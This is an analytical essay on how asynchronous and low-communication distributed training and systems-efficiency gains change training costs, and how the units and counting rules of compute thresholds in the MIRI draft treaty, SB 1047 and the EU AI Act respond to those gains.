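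Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, tested ten optimizers with this delay. In a model with 360 million parameters, the delay raised the loss from 2.612 to 2.890 with AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, but only from 2.578 to 2.590 with Muon, a newer optimizer. The researchers also tried to make up for the previous step's missing information by applying the newest available update twice and subtracting the one before it. This correction removed 90% of AdamW's extra loss and 71% of Muon's.

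They then trained a 10-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with Muon on 200 billion tokens. The loss was 1.906 with an ordinary pipeline, 1.911 with the delay, and 1.906 with the delay and the correction. They didn't test runs of trillions of tokens, but in a smaller model the gap didn't grow between 50 and 200 billion tokens.

*Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) is more pessimistic and calls staleness "a fundamental barrier" to scaling these pipelines. Zmushko and colleagues attribute much of the problem to an older schedule, in which the delay differs between stages and grows with the number of stages. When they used that schedule with 16 stages, even their best setup lost more than 0.03. How much asynchronous training degrades results therefore depends heavily on the schedule and the optimizer. Engineers can adopt Muon to tolerate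 the delay, but it also improves training when there is no delay.

### Local updates

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, goes further. It trains several copies of the model separately and combines them only occasionally:

1. Each copy starts from the same parameters and takes, say, 30 ordinary training steps on its own data.
2. Each copy calculates how far its parameters have moved.
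3. The program averages these movements and treats the average as a gradient.
4. A second optimizer uses this gradient to update the shared model, and every copy restarts from the result.

This isn't equivalent to data parallelism, because after the first step each copy calculates its gradients at different parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, write that DiLoCo "fundamentally alters training dynamics". They compared its loss with that of data parallelism on the same number of tokens, tuning both methods separately for models up to 2.4 billion parameters and predicting the best settings for larger ones:

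| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow and increases with the number of copies. One reason for the increase is that each copy gets a smaller share of the batch. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) links this smaller share to poorer updates from each copy's optimizer.

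The first column shows training with one copy of the model, where there is nothing to synchronize and so no communication to save. DiLoCo still beats ordinary training there because its second optimizer makes it a better learning method.

Because loss falls slowly with compute, these small percentage differences in loss correspond to larger differences in compute. By the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, two copies at 10 billion parameters need about 4% fewer operations than ordinary training to reach a given loss, and four copies need about 6% more. Eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters need about 25% more.

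DiLoCo reduced total communication more than 100-fold. In a simulation of training a 405-billion-parameter model, data parallelism needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to spend half the time computing, while DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second when it synchronized every 100 steps.

Engineers can also compress the data the copies send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with about 17 groups of at least eight GPUs contributing at a time. Each group sent only the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed for 32-bit numbers, a 146-fold reduction on top of the saving from synchronizing every 30 steps.

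Each group adds what it didn't send to its next update. Suppose the two values in its update are 5 and 3 every round, and it can send only one. It sends the 5 first and keeps the 3. In the next round, adding the kept 3 to the new one gives about 6, so it sends that instead of the 5. Small but persistent changes therefore still get sent, but later. Compression needn't raise the loss. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that this method could reach a lower loss than DiLoCo at all four synchronization intervals it compared.

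The groups in the Covenant run spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional data center. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models used different data and training recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, so this comparison can't isolate any loss in quality caused by the method. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far from the frontier by 2026.

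Google's latest version no longer requires the copies to stay in step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program merges updates from whichever copies are ready, so a broken chip stops only its own copy. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on vision tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 with data parallelism. These scores are too noisy to rule out a slightly higher loss.

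The rule for when to merge copies greatly affects the results. In a test on two generations of chips with different speeds, waiting for all eight copies gave an average score of 37.6 on vision tasks. Merging as soon as one copy was ready lowered the score to 25.7, and adding a short grace period for the others raised it to 37.0.

In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the new method did useful work 88% of the time. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives 27% for data parallelism, but that baseline can't continue without its failed chips. The paper's stronger baseline, which can continue without them, reaches 58%.

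### Distance and verification

"Parallelism" is therefore too broad a category for deciding what counts as algorithmic progress. Its effect on operation efficiency varies, and so does the amount of communication:

| Scheme | When chips exchange data | Operation gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Several times per layer | 1 |
| Data parallelism or ZeRO, same batch size | Every step | 1 |
| Batch raised from the critical size to four times that | Every step, but fewer steps | 0.4 |
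| DiLoCo, 2 copies, 10 billion parameters | Every 30 steps | 1.04 |
| DiLoCo, 4 copies, 10 billion parameters | Every 30 steps | 0.94 |
| DiLoCo, 8 copies, 2.4 billion parameters | Every 30 steps | 0.80 |

Local-update methods change the learning algorithm the most. They do so to reduce communication, which also makes them suitable for training across distant sites. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

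A regulator might care about this even if the operation gain were exactly 1. The MIRI draft relies on keeping large clusters in monitored facilities, and inspectors can find one large site more easily than many small ones. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on computers contributed by volunteers. They warn that the shift away from single sites could make training runs harder to detect and shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that physical detection of frontier runs could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling, though it also cites doubts about whether low-communication methods can keep up with the frontier.

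Large companies have a different reason to spread training out, which is that enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centers first. Limits on local-update research could therefore help with verification, whether or not the research counts as algorithmic progress. Data parallelism, tensor parallelism and ZeRO raise this concern much less because their chips have to communicate at every step.

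## How much training cost systems work has saved

Estimates of how much systems work has cut the cost of training range from 1.1-fold to about 20-fold. Most of the spread comes from how well tuned the program was to begin with, because a team can gain a lot on the same chips by improving a crude program but little by improving a well-tuned one.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Some of the best-documented evidence comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. In early 2024 a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took 45 minutes. Entrants cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 the record was about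 1 minute 26 seconds, a 31-fold speedup over Karpathy's program.

The chips and the data stay the same throughout, so the whole improvement comes from better learning methods and systems work. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, tried to separate the two. Gundlach had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate how many tokens and operations each record used, then compared the fall in operations with the fall in time. By these estimates, operations fell about 28-fold, almost as much as time did. Everything that didn't reduce operations, such as higher utilization and shorter number formats, contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

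The 1.1-fold gain is a net figure, and the gain from systems work alone was probably larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that entrants once gained 9% by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, which is nearly the whole 1.1-fold. Another record came from making training 30% faster with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that produces fast kernels for unusual attention patterns. If neither step had changed the number of operations, the two together would have given a 1.4-fold gain. So either some of the gain came from skipping operations, which a new kernel can make practical, or other changes lowered utilization and the systems work made up for it. Startup time also lowers the figure, because the clock includes preparing the kernels and loading data, which take up a larger share of a 90-second run than of a 45-minute one.

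Karpathy's 2024 program was also hard to improve because it already had fused kernels and FlashAttention. Earlier programs had easier gains available. PyTorch's *Accelerating large language models* quotes Karpathy on the "most dramatic optimization" to an older program, nanoGPT, which was increasing the vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304. The extra 47 entries do nothing useful and make the output layer 0.1% larger, but the program ran about 25% faster because 50,304 is a multiple of 64, which suits the GPU's matrix units.

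The contest also provides little evidence about large clusters, because its eight GPUs are in one machine and don't have to exchange data over a slow network. Large runs lose much of their time to that exchange.

### What GPT-2 cost in 2019 and later

To estimate what engineers had gained before 2024, Gundlach compared two runs that produced models of similar quality. OpenAI's largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag in 2024 for $672. Gundlach divides the saving into three parts:

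- **Cheaper chips.** In 2019, $8 an hour rented a Google TPU v3 device with a peak of 420 trillion operations per second. In 2024, $3.44 rented an H100, for which Gundlach uses a peak of 1,979 trillion. Peak operations per dollar therefore rose 11-fold.
- **Fewer operations.** Karpathy's run needed about a third as many, thanks to better data and fewer repeated passes over it.
- **Everything else.** $50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 is about $1,515, and $1,515 ÷ $672 is 2.25.

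Gundlach's post reports 2.25, which follows from the hardware factor of 11 in its appendix. The main calculation rounds that factor to 10, which would give 2.5.

The choice of peak rate makes a bigger difference. The H100's ordinary 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, half the figure Gundlach uses. With the lower peak, chips improved only 5.5-fold per dollar and the remainder doubles. The remainder also depends on how many times OpenAI's run went through its data, which OpenAI didn't publish. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, but other estimates range from 12 to 100.

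| H100 peak rate (trillion per second) | $50,000 and 10 passes | $43,000 and 10 passes | $43,000 and 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,979 | 2.25 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| 989 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Gundlach rejects 20 passes because they would push the remainder below 1, which would mean that software got worse. This objection does not apply if the 16-bit peak is used.

The rule of 6 can be used to check which row is more plausible. If OpenAI's model saw 100 billion tokens, training took 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The $43,000 estimate assumes 32 TPU devices running for a week, which could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at their peak, so utilization was about 11%. Karpathy's $672 bought 195 hours on an H100. If his run used a third as many operations as OpenAI's, its utilization was about 43% of the 16-bit peak, or about 22% of Gundlach's figure. For a carefully optimized program on a single machine, 43%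 is more plausible.

However, Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could easily be off by a factor of four, so the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to quite large.

A later replication allows another estimate. By January 2026 Karpathy's nanochat program could beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100s. That cost about $73, a 600-fold saving over seven years by Karpathy's account, which Willison (2026) quotes. Byrnes suggests this split:

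6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (systems optimizations) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend. Byrnes offers the others as guesses that fit the total, so the 2.5 isn't independent evidence for a gain of that size.

An experiment on the other factors supports this estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Better data cut the operations needed 12-fold and better models cut them 3.7-fold, or 44-fold together if the two savings multiply. Byrnes's guesses for the same two factors come to 40-fold. Using 44 in the split leaves 600 ÷ 6 ÷ 44, or about 2.3,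 for systems work. The close agreement is partly luck, because the two comparisons use different tests and the benchmark results are noisy.

Parker Whitfill, whose work Gundlach builds on, addresses a different question and estimates a much larger total, a 707-fold speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware, including gains from BF16 and FlashAttention. Whitfill puts the reduction in operations at about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years, which would leave roughly 17- to 26-fold for faster execution. That fits Gundlach's description of Whitfill's finding, that gains beyond the reduction in operations were substantial but smaller.

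One way to hold hardware fixed is to estimate how slowly the old program would run on a modern chip. A program that doesn't use the chip's fast 16-bit arithmetic would run very slowly. Under Gundlach's method, however, most of the gain from using that arithmetic counts as hardware progress, because the chip's peak rate already includes it.

### Utilization in large runs

Large runs cost too much to repeat with old software, so utilization is the main evidence for them. GPT-3 is a useful starting point. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives its training as 3.14 × 10²³ operations on 10,000 V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, over 14.8 days. At the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations per second, those chips could have done 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so utilization was about 20%. The other figures in this table are ones that developers published:

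| Run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | about 20% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38 to 43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| Beam | 2026 | B300s | 21% |

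Utilization in the largest runs roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM and has shown no clear trend since. Each H100 in the Llama 3.1 run did about 16 times as much useful work per second as each V100 in the GPT-3 run, because the H100's peak 16-bit throughput is about eight times as high and utilization was about twice as high.

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, written about four years after GPT-3, arrives at a similar figure. Its central estimate is that training a model as good as GPT-3 would take 413 times less chip time, adjusted for peak speed, but only 170 times fewer operations. It attributes the difference to a 2.5-fold gain in what it calls hardware efficiency, which includes faster number formats as well as utilization. The number is an informed guess, because the author combined subjective probability ranges for each improvement and isn't a machine-learning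 practitioner. Epoch AI's interactive model at the time assumed a slightly larger gain of 1.35-fold a year, or 3.3-fold over four years.

MLPerf Training could give a much better measurement. Its closed division holds the learning method constant, so any speedup between two rounds on the same chips would come almost entirely from software. NVIDIA instead compares two generations of chips. On the Llama 3.1 405B test, 512 Hopper GPUs took 269 minutes and 512 Blackwell GPUs took 121, a 2.2-fold speedup. Each processor on a Blackwell chip does twice as many matrix operations per clock cycle as one on a Hopper chip, so the hardware could account for nearly all of the speedup. NVIDIA also credits its software, but we can't tell from these two times how much the software added.

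Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with other software on the same chips. It trained models 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's software but only 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, which was already optimized. The measured speedup therefore depended on the baseline as much as it does in the speedrun.

### How far systems gains can go

Byrnes argues that savings from systems work on a given chip and training setup are limited, since utilization can't exceed 100% and numbers can't use fewer than 1 bit. Byrnes guesses that systems work might make training 20 times as fast if the first version was a "slapdash implementation", and perhaps 3 times as fast if engineers had already spent many months on the easy improvements. Byrnes rejects the idea that the gain keeps multiplying, for example from 10-fold after two years to 100-fold after four.

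Better utilization can make a training run at 40% utilization at most 2.5 times as fast. At the gain of 1.35-fold a year that Epoch AI assumed in its model, engineers would reach that limit in about three years. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers on a chip that multiplies them four times as fast would raise the limit to 10-fold, before subtracting the extra training that 4-bit rounding makes necessary. If a chip could multiply 1-bit numbers 16 times as fast as 16-bit ones, the limit at full utilization would be 40-fold, and a gain of 10-fold every two years would pass it in just over three years.

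Strassen's method and similar shortcuts can push utilization above 100% when it is calculated from the nominal operation count, but the gains on a single chip still have a ceiling.

New chips, however, raise the maximum possible speed and usually widen the gap between it and the speed software reaches. NVIDIA timed matrix multiplications in NVFP4 against BF16 on layers from a protein model. With the numbers already in 4-bit form, NVFP4 was 4.01 times as fast. When the program also had to convert the numbers at each step, as it does in training, NVFP4 was only 2.69 times as fast. If engineers eliminated the conversion time, these multiplications would run about 1.5 times as fast as they do with it. That gain wasn't available on chips without fast 4-bit arithmetic.

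The flat utilization in the table is also compatible with a lot of useful work. The number of chips in a run grew from thousands to tens of thousands, and each generation of chips needed new kernels. Suppose each new generation doubles the peak rate, but old software loses a quarter of its utilization on the new chips. These numbers are invented for the example:

| Generation | Peak rate | Utilization with new software | Speed | Utilization with old software | Speed |
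|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 40% | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 2 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 22.5% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 40% | 8 | 17% | 3.4 |

By the third generation, the runs with new software are 2.4 times as fast as they would have been without it, and the gap is still growing. Utilization in those runs alone does not show this gain. The ceiling limits how much systems work can add to the trend in chip performance, but the loss from stopping the work could keep growing as long as chips keep changing. Nobody has measured how fast utilization would fall, because no large developer has stopped doing systems work.

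Another objection is that the best measurements come from small runs. Gundlach says companies invest so much in FlashAttention and parallelism because these methods mainly make larger models possible, a benefit that doesn't appear as a lower cost for a small model. Gundlach adds that reinforcement learning still has major utilization problems. The gap between the fall in time and the fall in operations is larger in the speedrun's medium track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, than in the small track. This is weak evidence that systems gains grow with scale, because the medium track's comparison starts from a different baseline.

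### Why a falling loss curve can't settle the question

Evidence from the frontier became available in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All the losses are for the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

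Better systems work could have contributed, but the curve can't show how much. The loss that a developer reaches depends on a product of several terms:

effective training = chip-hours × peak rate × utilization × operation efficiency

A point on the curve gives a date and a loss, so at best it shows the combined effect of the number of chips, their utilization and the learning method. If OpenAI had raised utilization by 25%, its chips would have done 25% more operations in the same time and the loss would have fallen. Buying 25% more chips would have lowered the loss by the same amount, as would a learning method that needed 20% fewer operations. To separate these causes, an analyst would need each model's operation count, chip-hours, chip type and number format.

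Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a rise from 40% can't sustain a faster decline in training cost for long. It could still help cause a sudden drop, especially if it came just as a developer moved to new chips and lower-precision number formats.

A simpler explanation needs no new kind of progress. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power that had been available for some time. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact, and part of it rests on guesses about which models share the same pretraining. Some of the fixes may have been systems work, but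 gw doesn't say.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that gains in "compute efficiency" appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That phrase could mean fewer operations for the same result or more operations from the same chips. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also published Anthropic's loss curve, which shows loss over time and so doesn't separate these causes either.

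### A range for the savings

Since 2019 or 2020, systems work has probably made training about 2 to 5 times cheaper, on top of the gains from cheaper chips and fewer operations. The GPT-2 comparison gives roughly 2 to 4.5, the rise in utilization since GPT-3 gives 2 to nearly 3, and the two broader estimates are both 2.5. These estimates aren't fully independent, since most of them rely on the same few GPT-2 and GPT-3 runs. Much of the gain seems to have come early. Utilization in large runs had doubled by 2022, while systems gains in the speedrun were only about 1.1-fold from 2024 to 2026.

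The range covers the cost of doing a given number of operations in pretraining, relative to the chips' peak performance. It leaves out most of the benefit of shorter number formats when the chip's peak rate already includes them. For old code running on a new chip, a figure near 20-fold is more appropriate. The range also excludes models that nobody could have trained without the new software, and the slowdown in training that would follow if engineers stopped adapting software to new chips.

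## How the unit of a training cap decides what efficiency does to it

Lawmakers could cap training by operations, chip time, cluster size, money, energy or measured capability, and the unit they choose determines which efficiency gains let developers do more under the cap. If systems work cuts the cost of training to a third, a developer with a capped budget can train three times as much, but one with a capped number of operations can't train any more than before.

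### What each unit leaves free to grow

Effective training is the product of chip-hours, peak rate, utilization and operation efficiency. A cap on operations limits the product of the first three, so a developer can get more effective training under it only by improving operation efficiency. A cap on chip time limits only chip-hours, so a developer can also raise the peak rate or utilization. A cap on money allows all of these improvements and also lets a developer benefit from cheaper chips.

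The table shows how much effective training a developer can do under each cap after an improvement, relative to before. It uses the 50% speedup for 8-bit numbers from the earlier cost example and ignores their small effect on the loss.

| Unit of the cap | Utilization doubles | Training moves from 16 to 8 bits | A learning method needs half the operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, with all formats counted equally | 1× | 1× | 2× |
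| Chip time | 2× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Cluster size, over a fixed period | 2× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Money | 2× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Energy | between 1× and 2× | about 1.5× | 2× |
| Measured capability | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Raising utilization cuts energy use by less than it cuts chip time, because busier chips draw more power. Suppose a chip draws 500 watts at 40% utilization and 650 watts at 80% (invented figures). At 80%, the run takes half as long but uses 65% of the energy, so a cap on energy would allow about 1.5 times as much training.

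An efficiency gain can matter even where the table shows 1×. Under a cap on the operations in each run, doubling utilization lets the same chips finish twice as many runs a year, and a developer can use the extra runs for experiments. Under a cap on capability, better kernels make the permitted level cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it.

### A dollar threshold in practice

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a dollar threshold, but the governor vetoed it. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version that passed also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. For models made by fine-tuning a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

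The bill would have covered only models that exceeded both its compute and cost thresholds, so systems work could have exempted a model by making it cheaper to train. Suppose a run needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and costs $120 million at 40% utilization. At 50% utilization, it would cost $96 million. The bill would have covered the model at 40% utilization but not at 50%, even though the model is the same.

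At 2025 prices the two tests were roughly equivalent. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of 10²⁴ operations at around a million dollars, so 10²⁶ would cost about $100 million. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on rented B200 chips, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. With more efficient software than those estimates assume, the money test would exempt some models above 10²⁶ operations.

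Actual prices per operation vary a lot. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training run by the AI company Magic that used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about half as many as GPT-3, and cost about $0.5 million. At that price per operation, which is about three times MIRI's, $1 million buys only about 3 × 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴.

### How laws and drafts count operations

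MIRI would rather cap capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it might be too late. Developers can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, and inspectors can check it from outside by monitoring the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, gives similar reasons. It recommends using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better methods keep lowering the number of operations needed to reach any given level of capability.

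The thresholds differ in size and in what happens above them:

| Law or draft | Operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2025) | 10²³ | One of the criteria for a general-purpose AI model |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings duties such as evaluations and incident reports |
| US executive order (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |
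| MIRI draft | 10²² | Prior approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, for further training of models that predate the treaty | 10²³ | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |

The European Commission combines its criterion of 10²³ operations with a test of what the model can generate, such as text or images. Only the MIRI draft sets a cap. But all these thresholds need a rule for counting operations, which determines whether shorter number formats loosen them.

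The simplest rule counts every operation as one, whatever its floating-point precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, recommends this rule in its *Issue Brief* because capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations and much less on precision. The European Commission also tells developers to count this way. Erben and colleagues agree that models trained with the same number of operations in 32 and 16 bits differ only marginally. The gap in loss also remained small in the long training runs in 8 and 4 bits.

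Some rules may not cover integer operations. The revoked US order and SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations", and the Frontier Model Forum also includes both. The EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's counting rule doesn't mention integers. A developer who trained with 8-bit integers could argue that much of the run didn't count under the Act.

Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. They don't define "equivalent". If it means in proportion to the number of bits, a run of 10²³ operations in 8 bits is equivalent to 5 × 10²² in FP16, so it would count as 10²³. The same run in 32 bits would count as 2 × 10²³. A developer could therefore halve the count by moving from 32 to 16 bits, but couldn't reduce it further by using fewer bits.

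Another option is to give each format a weight. One proposal on an online forum counts an FP16 multiplication as 1.2 standard operations, an FP8 multiplication as 1, and a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7. Relative to FP16, FP8 therefore counts as 0.83 and 4-bit as 0.58. The proposal suggests basing the weights on comparisons of training runs that are identical except for the format.

The results for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, allow a rough test of these rules. By the earlier estimate, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe needs about 1.59 times as many operations as BF16 to reach the same loss. Applying the same conversion to the 1.2% gap that Agrusa and colleagues reported for their recipe gives 1.45. Dividing the permitted 4-bit operations by these factors shows how large a 16-bit run they are worth:

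| Counting rule, with a cap of 10²⁴ | 4-bit operations allowed | Worth in 16-bit operations, 2025 recipe | Worth in 16-bit operations, 2026 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All formats equal | 1 × 10²⁴ | 0.63 × 10²⁴ | 0.69 × 10²⁴ |
| Weights from the forum proposal | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| In proportion to the number of bits | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

If the cap counts operations equally at every precision, a developer at the cap gets the lowest loss by training in 16 bits and would use 4 bits only to save time or money. The forum proposal's weights are close to neutral, but the right weight changes whenever researchers find a better recipe. Counting operations in proportion to their bits would let a developer more than double the size of the run.

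Counting operations could go badly wrong with BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters that replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model performs, and suggest that the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token might become 0.16. A cap would then allow about 38 times as much training. But they get 0.16 by comparing energy use, not by counting operations. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 7.66 picojoules, against 0.20 for BitNet's arithmetic. Each parameter still needs an addition for each token, so removing every multiplication would reduce the count by about half. In a footnote, they also describe the new formula as one for running a model, although the 6 comes from training.

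### Utilization and repeated arithmetic

Higher utilization doesn't change the number of operations in a run, but it can change an estimate of that number if the developer uses the Commission's hardware-based method. The true number only has to be within 30% of the reported one. If engineers raise utilization from 40% to 50% but the developer still uses 40% in the estimate, the true number will be 25% above the reported one, which is within the margin. A developer who knows the new utilization is supposed to use it, but outsiders would find it hard to detect the error.

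Erben and colleagues point out that the peak rate also has to match the number format. If an inspector calculates the operations in an 8-bit run using the 16-bit peak, but with utilization measured against the 8-bit peak, they will count only half the operations.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a simpler hardware method, which multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak rate. The description doesn't mention utilization. Taken literally, the method gives 2.5 times the true number of operations at 40% utilization and 1.25 times at 80%. A developer could therefore lower the reported number by improving the software. A cap that used this estimate would in effect limit chip time rather than operations.

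The definitions also differ on whether to count arithmetic that engineers repeat to save memory. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude it, but the MIRI draft counts the "mathematical operations done" and makes no exception for repeats. Engineers who freed enough memory to stop repeating the forward pass could therefore train a third more under the MIRI cap. Memory-saving systems work such as ZeRO would loosen that cap slightly but not an EU threshold.

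The Commission's guidelines also exclude compute used for failed experiments and for exploratory research that results in "more efficient training techniques". A company could run thousands of experiments on 4-bit training without adding anything to the count for its next model. This exclusion makes sense when estimating one model's capabilities, but it means that thresholds on single models don't limit efficiency research.

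### Sixteen chips and the MIRI cap

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, on the assumption that they are too slow to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in a practical amount of time.

Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 16 × 990 trillion, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 40% utilization they do 6.3 × 10¹⁵, so 10²⁴ operations take 158 million seconds, or five years. Better software shortens this:

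| Number format | Utilization | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Operations in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40% | 18 days | 5.0 years | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit | 40% | 9 days | 2.5 years | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit | 60% | 6 days | 1.7 years | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| 4-bit | 60% | 3 days | 10 months | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The last row assumes newer chips that multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. It also assumes that training reaches 60% of the chips' peak 4-bit speed, which is very optimistic. At 30%, reaching the cap would again take 1.7 years.

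All four clusters have the same legal size because Scher and colleagues rate a chip by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second in 16 bits, which gives a rating of 15,840. In 8 bits it does twice as many, so its rating is the same. The draft therefore adjusts for precision when it measures a cluster, but when it counts operations, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. A developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits reaches 10²⁴ operations in half the time on the same cluster but is not allowed a larger run.

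Systems work therefore makes the 16-chip limit less protective, but it doesn't loosen the limit of 10²⁴ operations. The delay falls by two-thirds between the first and third rows of the table. To restore a five-year delay, the coalition would have to lower the chip limit to about five H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues already allow that it might have to fall to eight. But they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce.

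How much the erosion matters depends on how long a secret project would wait. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, at which 16 chips would take two years to reach the cap. MIRI's *Considerations* calls a run that long unprecedented and says somebody might detect it. According to Erben and colleagues, leading training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year. If a year is the practical maximum, 16 chips stay under the cap in the 8-bit rows but not in the 4-bit row.

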